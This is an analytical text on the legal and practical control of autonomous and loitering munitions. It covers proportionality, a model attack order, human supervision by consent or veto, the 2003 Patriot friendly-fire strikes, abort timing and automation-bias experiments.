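The law of armed conflict doesn't set a percentage chance of a mistake above which an attack becomes unlawful. The proportionality rule can't supply one, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A percentage also leaves out how bad the mistake would be. For example, an 18 percent chance of striking an empty excavator is less serious than a 1 percent chance of striking a full bus.

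States would struggle to agree on a number anyway. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026) traces many of the disputes about how the law applies to these weapons to much older disagreements about how to interpret the law.

The ICRC would probably consider the attack on the whole district indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful whatever its military advantage. It considers an attack on enemy vehicles indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. It takes the same view of activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. On that view, identifying the look-alikes is a legal duty as well as good staff work.

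A commander might object that every weapon makes mistakes. When a guided bomb hits the wrong building, lawyers ask whether the attackers took feasible precautions and whether the expected harm was excessive, rather than automatically calling the attack indiscriminate. A strict reading of the ICRC's test could forbid an attack near a single parked excavator.

The objection is reasonable when the risk is a few percent, where the ordinary tests of precaution and proportionality seem more suitable. It is much weaker at 55 percent, because the commander would be launching an attack that is more likely than not to strike something civilian by mistake. It would be hard to claim afterwards that nobody expected this.

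To judge proportionality, the staff have to estimate how many people the engagements would harm. Suppose one person is usually working in or beside each machine in the northern part, and a strike would kill or injure that person. False engagements would then harm between 0.2 and 0.6 people on average. Correct engagements can do more harm. If one of the six howitzers stands against an occupied farmhouse, and a strike on it would injure two people inside, that gun alone adds 1.8 people (0.9 × 2) to the expected harm. Excluding the farmhouse would reduce the expected harm far more than halving the munitions' error rate.

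The ICRC would also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a village losing its water because a munition destroyed the excavator that was repairing the main. The commander weighs the total against the advantage of silencing the guns. Averages can mislead, so the staff should present the results for both error rates and describe the worst plausible outcome. Even when the total is modest, the commander must still take feasible precautions, which favours attacking before the farms start work if that would achieve as much.

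A division can still set its own percentage. It might require a brigade to refer any attack with more than a 20 percent chance of a false engagement, calculated at the higher error rate. The brigade would then know when to ask, but an attack below that threshold may still be unlawful.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits leave some howitzers in action, and residents on the road may die as a result. Searching only the northern part leaves 1.8 more guns in action on average, and excluding the farmhouse leaves another 0.9. An enemy who works out the boundaries can park guns beside a gravel pit or a clinic. Using civilians as a shield is unlawful, but the attacker must still meet its own duties. Short authorisations can expire just as a gun comes out to fire, and launching in small groups gives the surviving crews time to move.

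Some of these drawbacks are smaller than they look. At the higher error rate, a quarter of the strikes across the whole district would hit civilian machines, so loose limits would also waste munitions. The brigade can attack some of the excluded guns by other means, for example by waiting until the howitzer leaves the farmhouse and an observer can direct a shell at it.

If the commander needs to destroy more guns, the staff can compare the effects of relaxing each limit. Here, searching for longer would add almost nothing unless new guns appear, while searching the rest of the district would add 1.8 guns and 30 look-alikes. Searching the northern part again after taking new photographs may be better than either.

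### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more thorough way to record such decisions, called an advance control directive. The directive would govern an autonomous system during a set period when people can't communicate with it or intervene. The idea borrows from the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

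The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operations specialists. Together they would run the mission in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up uneventful stretches. They would then decide what the system should do in each situation. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the conditions and scenarios in the directive. It would also keep a record and send it to the commander once contact resumes. The howitzer munitions could use this comparison as a stopping condition and break off if they detect many more tracked vehicles than the staff counted.

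Devitt lists nine kinds of content:

- a general description of the system, including its sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions and parameters that the directive authorises
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to subordinates on the battlefield
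- safety procedures
- arrangements for recovering a damaged system
- the records it must keep for later review

The commander who signs would need to know the system thoroughly. More senior commanders could work from a summary of its main decision points, but Devitt suggests they should still accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

A patient's consent counts for little if the doctor withheld important facts. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who received only partial information can't be fully responsible. A staff officer who showed the brigade commander the results for the 2 percent error rate but left out those for the 6 percent rate would undermine the commander's decision in this way.

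Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter in medicine, where conditions change quickly and real cases are hard to foresee. Devitt replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system won't depart from its agreed instructions. But following instructions reliably doesn't help when the situation has changed, as it did in the schoolyard case.

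Medical consent is also a poor model for the commander's signature, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of farmers who have not agreed to them. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders don't endanger themselves by signing, and answers that they risk legal blame and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders more careful, but the farmers still have no say in the decision.

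A directive could also become a formality. Devitt worries about people treating serious decisions as box-ticking, and a form with nine headings encourages that. The chapter deliberately sets no specific operational limits, so a staff could fill in every heading and still authorise a day-long search over a town.

Adding detail to the order won't necessarily help. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and concludes that commanders and their autonomous systems both need to be agile. But the brigade's munitions can't improvise, and a directive with dozens of branches would be hard to check.

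Devitt's idea would probably work best as a standing document that the unit prepares before deployment. It would cover whatever stays the same from one attack to the next, such as the munition's weaknesses and the records it keeps. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of such directives, so most of the work would go into the first one for each weapon. The commander would then need only a page for each attack, with the area, times and numbers.

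### A model order

The brigade's staff choose the northern part of the district but exclude the farmhouse and a gravel pit where eight of the ten look-alikes stand. They also choose early morning, before the farms start work and traffic builds up. That leaves 5 howitzers and 2 look-alikes. With six munitions they expect about 4.5 correct engagements, and a 4 percent chance of a false one at the test rate or 12 percent at the higher rate. The order might read:

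1. **Purpose.** Stop the howitzers in the northern area from shelling the town and the road, so that the residents can leave. Do not launch if the shelling has stopped or a truce has begun.
2. **Targets.** Strike self-propelled howitzers only. Use target profile 7 and software version 3.2.
3. **Area.** Search inside the red line on map 4. Do not strike inside the blue circles around the gravel pit and the farmhouse.
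4. **Time.** Munitions may strike only between 05:30 and 06:15 local time.
5. **Number.** Launch three munitions. Launch up to three more only after the intelligence officer has examined photographs of the first strikes and the brigade commander has agreed.
6. **Check before each launch.** The intelligence officer confirms, from photographs less than 30 minutes old, that the area contains no more than two look-alikes and that no civilians are near the howitzers. Without this confirmation, do not launch.
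7. **Stopping.** The operator aborts every munition if a truce begins, if civilians or more look-alikes enter the area, or if a munition strikes anything other than a howitzer. The operations officer watches for news of a truce, and the intelligence officer watches for the rest. The operator does not need permission to abort.
8. **Lost contact.** A munition that loses contact may search for ten more minutes. It then flies to the empty field marked on map 4 and destroys itself.
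9. **Conflicts.** If two limits conflict, the stricter one applies.
10. **Authority.** The brigade commander approved this order at 04:50. Nobody may launch after 05:50, or after a change to the targets, area or software, without a new approval.

Many mistakes in attack orders come from phrases that a soldier could interpret sensibly but a munition can't apply. In others, the drafter doesn't state who is responsible for a task or when it ends.

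| Faulty wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Search until fuel runs out" | The size of the fuel tank sets the duration, however old the photographs are |
| "Avoid populated areas" | The munition has no boundary to follow, and the staff may disagree about which farms count |
| "Strike enemy artillery" | The phrase covers mortars and towed guns, which the target profile does not |
| "Strike only at 95 percent confidence" | The figure is not the chance that the object is a howitzer |
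| "Abort if the situation changes" | Nobody has the job of watching, or knows which changes matter |
| "Valid until further notice" | The approval outlasts the facts that justified it |
| "Same limits as yesterday" | The guns, the machines and the no-strike list may all have changed |

Relying on a confidence score is the most tempting of these faults, because the number looks like a safeguard. Devitt explains that when a sensor reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, the figure measures how well the object fits the software's model. The object may be cardboard cut-outs of wheels that the enemy has made to fool the sensor.

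Contradictions between limits are harder to spot. A munition that loses contact at 06:10 has ten more minutes under line 8 but only five under line 4. Line 9 resolves this in the order, but the crew also have to check that the munition's settings resolve it the same way. A second person should read the settings back against the order before launch, since a mistyped boundary would give the munition a different limit from the one the staff set.

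Before the commander signs, an officer who did not help draft the order should look for situations it handles badly. Persi Paoli and colleagues designed their land, sea and air scenarios partly to test rules of engagement and procedures this way. For the howitzers, the officer might ask what happens if a harvester breaks down beside a gun, or if residents set out early when the second group of munitions is already in the air. If the answer depends on what the drafter had in mind, the staff should rewrite the line.

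## Supervising and stopping the weapon

The crew launches the first three munitions at 05:10. After that, the brigade can affect the attack only by radio, and only if someone notices a problem in time. That person's influence depends largely on what the munition does if they don't intervene.

### Consent, veto and no supervision

Under consent, the weapon shows a person what it has found and strikes only if that person approves. Under veto, it strikes unless the person stops it. An unsupervised weapon strikes without giving anyone the chance to approve or stop the strike. The table compares the three arrangements for a munition that has found what may be a howitzer.

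| | Consent | Veto | No supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The object and its surroundings | The same, with a countdown | Nothing, or a report afterwards |
| Time to act | Until the target leaves or the munition runs out of fuel | Until the countdown ends or the munition can no longer turn away | None |
| If nobody acts | No strike | Strike | Strike |
| If the link fails | No strike | Depends on the munition's settings | Strike |
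| Main danger | A real howitzer escapes | The munition strikes an excavator before anyone objects | The munition strikes an excavator and nobody could have objected |

A munition under consent is not acting as an autonomous weapon, but one under veto is harder to classify in practice. If the operator is overloaded, confused or cut off, a weapon under veto behaves just like an unsupervised one. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws this conclusion from more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist on the Patriot air-defence system. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

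### Twenty seconds to decide

Suppose an air-defence battery protects an airfield. Its software flags radar tracks as possible missiles at random moments, averaging 2.4 a minute. One supervisor reviews the tracks in the order they were flagged and needs 15 seconds for each. The battery fires 20 seconds after flagging a track unless the supervisor has vetoed the shot.

The supervisor can fall behind even though reviews take only 36 seconds of each minute on average, or 60 percent of the time, because tracks arrive unevenly. A minute may pass without any, and then three may appear almost together. The supervisor can't use the earlier idle time to review them.

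The average wait in a queue like this is the busy share multiplied by the review time, divided by twice the idle share: (0.6 × 15) ÷ (2 × 0.4), or about 11 seconds. The review takes another 15 seconds, so the supervisor reaches a judgment on the average track after about 26 seconds, when the battery has already fired.

Halving the load to 1.2 tracks a minute cuts the average to about 18 seconds, which is within the 20-second limit, but individual tracks can still exceed it. A review takes 15 seconds, so the supervisor must start within 5 seconds. About 23 percent of tracks wait longer than that at the lower load, compared with about 51 percent at the original load.

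Assuming random arrivals is also fairly optimistic, because an enemy tends to fire missiles together. If five tracks appear at once, the supervisor finishes judging the first after 15 seconds and the second after 30. The battery fires on the other four before anyone has judged them.

### What the commander can change

The commander can reduce the load, divide the sky into sectors, add people or change what happens by default.

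| Arrangement | Average time to a judgment | Judged within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, 2.4 tracks a minute | 26 seconds | 49% |
| One supervisor, 1.2 tracks a minute | 18 seconds | 77% |
| Two supervisors, each with half the tracks | 18 seconds | 77% |
| Two supervisors sharing one list | 16 seconds | 93% |

Two supervisors do better with a shared list than with separate sectors, because neither sits idle while tracks wait for the other. The display must then assign each track to one supervisor, because otherwise both may review the same one. Separate sectors still make sense if each supervisor knows the local air traffic well enough to review it faster.

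A single supervisor can also judge more tracks in time by skipping any they can't finish reviewing before the battery fires. In the original example, this raises the share judged in time from 49 to about 70 percent. Nobody reviews the remaining 30 percent, but under the first procedure the supervisor was spending time on shots that the battery had already fired. Shorter reviews would also help, provided they are just as careful.

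Reducing the load usually means flagging fewer harmless objects. The battery could use narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, or planners could route friendly aircraft away from it. If the threat is slow drones and the battery can safely wait 40 seconds, one supervisor can judge about 85 percent of tracks in time even at the original load.

The default matters most when these measures fall short. At 2.4 tracks a minute, more than 70 of the 144 tracks the battery flags each hour reach the time limit before the supervisor has finished reviewing them. The battery fires on those tracks under veto and lets them pass under consent. If nearly all are friendly aircraft, consent is clearly safer. During a missile salvo, consent could let most of the missiles through.

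The battery could also use both, with veto for fast objects on a ballistic path and consent for anything that might be an aircraft. Patriot's design makes this difficult. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

### The Patriot strikes of 2003

The Patriot air defense system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

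The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

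The inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic.
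- Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

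Accounts differ on how much choice the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide and launched the missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the crew had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

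Hawley reports that after this strike, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. They wanted a second look before anything fired.

On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its ship from central Iraq. In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and their command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

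Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a false missile track and the officer in charge at the centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the track indicated and homed in on the jet instead.

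Central Command's account implies that people consented to the strike because several mistaken reports looked like independent confirmation, while Hawley's implies that nobody consented. Commanders had improvised a form of consent by holding back the launchers, but the officer who released them either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in. An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

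Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. The board found that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. Two of the eleven engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft.

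The board recommended more operator oversight and control, better identification equipment and better shared information about air traffic. The Air Force had already imposed a blunter restriction after the second strike, barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get such approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came in that war, so the restriction was never tested against one.

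The Army added a satellite radio link and improved the identification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also tried out a larger coordination centre to replace the two people who had made these decisions in a van. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, which addressed a weakness identified in an Army briefing. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

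After the changes, crews still made similar mistakes far too often in an operational test of new software, according to Hawley's 2007 review. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that crews changed jobs before they became proficient.

The board wanted people to have more control over each engagement, while Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a fast automated system for long. Both views are consistent with requiring an operator's consent to fire whenever there is time, and relying on the operator's veto only in emergencies such as a mass missile attack, where Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary.

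### What the screen has to show

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the officer lacked one simple piece of information, the batteries' current mode. Puscas proposes three requirements that cover this: operators should be able to see what the system is doing, understand what it will do next, and influence it.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which Puscas quotes, similarly requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For the brigade's munitions, a useful screen would show:

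- **Default:** "Strikes in 18 seconds unless you abort" is better than "AUTO", because it tells the operator what silence will do.
- **Limits:** The map shows the search boundary, the exclusion zones, each munition's position and the time left.
- **Object:** The picture includes the surroundings as well as the suspected howitzer, and shows when the munition took it.
- **Link:** A clock shows the time since the last message, and a line of text states what the munition will do if contact doesn't return.
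- **Abort:** The operator can see the last moment at which an abort will work, and then whether the munition has received and obeyed it.

The items should appear together. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for controlling drone fleets, reviews research showing that separate camera, status and map displays make it hard to keep a coherent picture. Operators also have to rotate the views in their heads to work out which way a drone is facing. With separate windows, an operator in the brigade's case could see a family in one and abort the wrong munition in another.

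A simple screen can still mislead its operator. Puscas reports that many specialists think simplification merely hides a system's complexity. If the brigade's screen showed only a green box marked "howitzer", the operator could not tell that the object was an excavator. Too much information also causes problems. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after a complicated and poorly designed display gave the crew the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

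Good design can't keep a bored operator alert either. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance. More reliable systems make the problem worse, because operators who rarely see a fault become less ready to deal with one.

Puscas describes remedies such as prompting the operator to check the system's status, or assigning tasks that involve searching for particular objects. The most useful tasks are those the operation needs anyway. The howitzer order limits the number of look-alikes in the search area, so the operator could count them on every pass. Counting them would keep the operator involved and might reveal a reason to abort.

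### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can manage. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a robot can work usefully on its own divided by the time a person must spend on it. If a munition can search for 60 seconds between checks and each check takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is four. Like the average workload in the air-defence example, this estimate assumes that the munitions don't need attention at the same time.

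DARPA, the US military research agency, ran the most ambitious field trials under its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at an Army training site built like a town, one person wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground and air robots. Sensors recorded signs of workload such as heart rate, speech and noise. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds and classified it as overload in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

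This is impressive, but the commander was not approving strikes. The commander would order a group of robots to survey a building, and software would choose suitable robots and plan their routes. The robots identified hostile people, civilians and explosives by reading printed tags, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a howitzer or an excavator. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week.

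The commander also had help from people who changed batteries and walked through the launch area to reactivate robots knocked out during the exercise. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work into five roles. Its commander set the mission and adjusted the plan but did not directly command the swarm.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to watching for trouble. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. The first study, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by no more than two between clips. The second, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and larger changes.

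Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, though participants often still felt burdened after a small decrease. When the size jumped by eight, accuracy fell below the level for a swarm of constant size, and it rose when the size dropped by eight. The participants were recruited from an online platform, were not trained operators, and were not asked to judge targets. Still, the result is a reason to add munitions gradually. Launching three and then three more, as the howitzer order does, is probably easier on the operator than launching six at once.

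None of these trials supports a fixed number of weapons per person. A commander can get a better figure by holding a rehearsal with the unit's own operators. The operators review realistic images, including several at once, while someone records how many they judge correctly and in time.

### When the link fails

All of this supervision depends on a working link. Under consent, jamming stops the attack altogether.

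Ukrainian forces have used a compromise between having a drone stop when it loses its link and letting it search for targets alone. In June 2025, they attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could follow its target and strike even if jamming cut its link. The article doesn't report how many drones had to strike without a link, so the operation is better evidence that forces now use this function in combat than of how accurately it works.

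Once a person has chosen the target, the remaining danger depends largely on the time between lock-on and impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. During that time a targeted lorry could drive into a village, or the software could transfer its lock to a similar vehicle. An order could allow lock-on only within 500 metres, which would cut the time to 18 seconds. Attacking parked bombers on a military airfield requires less caution than attacking a moving lorry on a public road.

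DARPA has also tested aircraft that keep working together without a communications link. *GURU* (2026) reports that DARPA's CODE programme showed one mission commander supervising several aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. While communications are down, though, the commander can't respond to anything the aircraft find, so they may work together well but act on an outdated order.

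### Calling a weapon back

A munition may allow several kinds of recall. The operator might command it to break off a single attack and keep searching, to end the mission and fly to a safe place, or to destroy itself. It might also deactivate itself when its time runs out or it loses contact. The crew should know which of these its munition can do, since destroying a munition over a farm can hurt the people the operator is trying to protect.

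An abort also takes time. Suppose the munition begins its dive 12 seconds before impact. The operator needs five seconds to notice a tractor driver beside the howitzer and three to find and press the right control. The signal then takes two seconds to arrive and the munition needs four to pull away, for a total of 14 seconds. Even with a working abort control, the operator would be too late to save a driver who comes into view as the dive begins. Making the munition circle once more before diving could give the operator another half a minute, at the risk that the howitzer moves.

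Delays within the chain of command can last much longer. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly aircraft. According to the investigation, the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

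Another missile came close enough to shake a second jet before falling into the sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under considerable stress, a week after the ships entered the Red Sea and hours after their first strikes on Yemen. People had the crucial information but did not give an order based on it. The howitzer order is meant to avoid this by letting the operator abort without permission. The unit should also agree on one phrase that means "abort everything", and let anyone on the radio net use it.

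### Changing shifts

A new operator takes over responsibility at once but needs time to understand the attack. Puscas reports one expert's suggestion that a system could stop altogether if its operator is suddenly replaced. This would be sensible for a munition that can circle safely but dangerous for a battery under missile attack.

Often the commander can simply avoid the problem. The howitzer order allows strikes between 05:30 and 06:15, so nobody should change shifts at 06:00. During longer operations, both operators should watch together for a while, with no new launches. The incoming operator then states aloud:

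- how many munitions are in the air, and where
- what each will do if nobody acts
- which links are weak or lost
- when the staff last checked the area for civilians
- what has worried the outgoing operator

The outgoing operator corrects any mistakes and stays responsible until the incoming operator says "I have control". If the incoming operator gets the mode wrong, as the officer in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 apparently did, the two catch a dangerous misunderstanding in time. If several munitions are in the air, the incoming operator can take them over a few at a time. The experiment by Hunt and colleagues gives this some support, since large sudden increases made people less accurate.

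### Releasing a weapon that nobody can recall

Some commanders will want to use a munition without an abort link, or to launch one where they expect jamming to block the link. They have a reasonable case, since crews can't call back an artillery shell either. Radio signals can also reveal the crew's position, and a munition that needs a link may fail when the troops or residents under fire need it most. The elements that the UN expert group adopted in September call for an ability to stop the weapon only "where feasible".

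A loitering munition is only partly comparable to a shell, because a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the munition may search for an hour. An abort link lets the commander call off the attack during that time, but it can also encourage the commander to accept a longer search than is wise.

Suppose civilians enter the search area about once every four hours, at unpredictable times. The chance that they arrive during a one-hour search is about 22 percent. The brigade has an abort link, but operators notice new arrivals in time in only 70 percent of cases, and the link works 60 percent of the time. The brigade can therefore stop the search in 42 percent of the cases where civilians arrive (0.7 × 0.6), which leaves a 13 percent overall chance that civilians arrive and the search continues.

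| Search | Chance that civilians arrive and the search continues |
|---|---|
| One hour, no recall | 22% |
| One hour, with recall | 13% |
| Ten minutes, no recall | 4% |
| Ten minutes, with recall | 2% |

With these invented figures, a ten-minute search that nobody can stop is safer than a one-hour search with an unreliable abort link. The ability to recall the weapon still roughly halves the remaining risk, so a commander who has it should use it.

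A weapon that nobody can recall is easiest to justify over open sea or empty desert, against objects that are military by nature, and for a short time. Among farms, the commander needs recent evidence that civilians are absent and a good reason to expect them to stay away until the munition stops. The howitzer order already carries a small version of this risk, because a munition that loses contact may search for up to ten more minutes. If residents start using the farm tracks before dawn, the commander should change the order so that a munition stops searching as soon as it loses contact.

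## Ordering attacks when time is short

At 05:48, two of the brigade's munitions are still circling the northern area when a reconnaissance crew reports three howitzers in a field two kilometres to the south. The guns are shelling the road, and some residents have already set out along it. The field lies outside the area the commander approved at 04:50, so the munitions can't strike there unless the commander moves the boundary. Gun crews here usually drive away about six minutes after their first shot, and two of those minutes have passed. The munitions need two more minutes to fly over and search the field. That leaves the commander, who has not slept all night, about two minutes to decide.

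The duty to take feasible precautions still applies, though less is feasible in two minutes than in an hour.

### What pressure does to the commander

People check less when they are in a hurry. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment published in 2025, found that they also rely more on software when comparing faces. It cites an earlier study in which people matched faces with about 60 percent accuracy, not far above guessing, after seeing them for a fifth of a second, and with nearly 90 percent accuracy when they had two seconds or no limit. In another study, novices and professional examiners both did worse with two seconds than with thirty. A very short look can be almost worthless, and the time needed depends on the task.

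Attention also narrows. While the guns are firing, the staff watch the guns, and perhaps nobody looks at the barn behind them.

Tired people are worse at noticing their own mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people searching for undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible targets. Fatigue didn't reduce detection with the software, but it made participants more confident about their false alarms. A commander who has been up all night therefore can't treat feeling certain as evidence that a target is real.

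War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when institutions reward throughput and tempo, AI-enabled work narrows the options before a commander knows there was a choice. Here, the fires officer's only proposal is to move the boundary. Nobody has suggested telling the residents to shelter behind the road embankment for 15 minutes.

The fear of losing the target is strong because everyone in the command post will know within minutes if the guns escape, whereas a family in the barn may not appear on any screen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This bias may restrain a commander who has to order a strike. Under veto, it could favor the strike, because the munition strikes if nobody does anything.

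### Where the deadline comes from

Defenders cannot delay an incoming missile, but many other deadlines come from a plan or a reporting schedule. Commanders can often tell which kind of deadline they face by asking who would be hurt if they attacked five minutes later.

| What sets the deadline | What five minutes' delay costs | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| A missile 40 seconds from an airfield | People on the airfield may die | Rely on settings and orders prepared beforehand |
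| Guns shelling a road with people on it | More shells land among them | Get the people under cover while the staff check |
| Guns about to drive away | The guns may fire later from somewhere else | Keep watching them and try again |
| Munitions running low on fuel | Two munitions | Let them end their mission |
| A division that wants six guns destroyed by seven | An awkward conversation | Ask for more time |

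The commander's situation combines several of these. The residents are in real danger, but the two-minute limit exists because the guns tend to leave, and once they leave they stop firing for a while.

Software can create urgency by speeding up the steps before a commander's decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, about twenty people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. A commander could use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them. Either way, far fewer people handle each target, so there are fewer who might notice that something is wrong.

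Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, worries that finding targets faster will lead to more destruction. He contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty a day. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't attack them all, and he argues that faster production removes this limit even if every strike is lawful. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether bitter enemies without such software would destroy any less. It still gives commanders a good reason to treat a growing target list as a set of options and not as a backlog.

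US commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the process of striking targets and AI that controls it. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

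### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, said to come from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time, and about three percentage points more often in harder rounds.

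People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong. These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it led them into error, because changing an answer is right when the advice is good.

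Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and measured errors directly. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following wrong advice, compared with about 18 percent for the public.

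That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The study also reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44 percent of rounds, and classifies this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. This figure is hard to interpret because the 516 rounds analyzed are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include many in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

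A smaller result may be more useful to commanders. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. People can apparently adjust their trust in an adviser to its test record if someone tells them what that record is.

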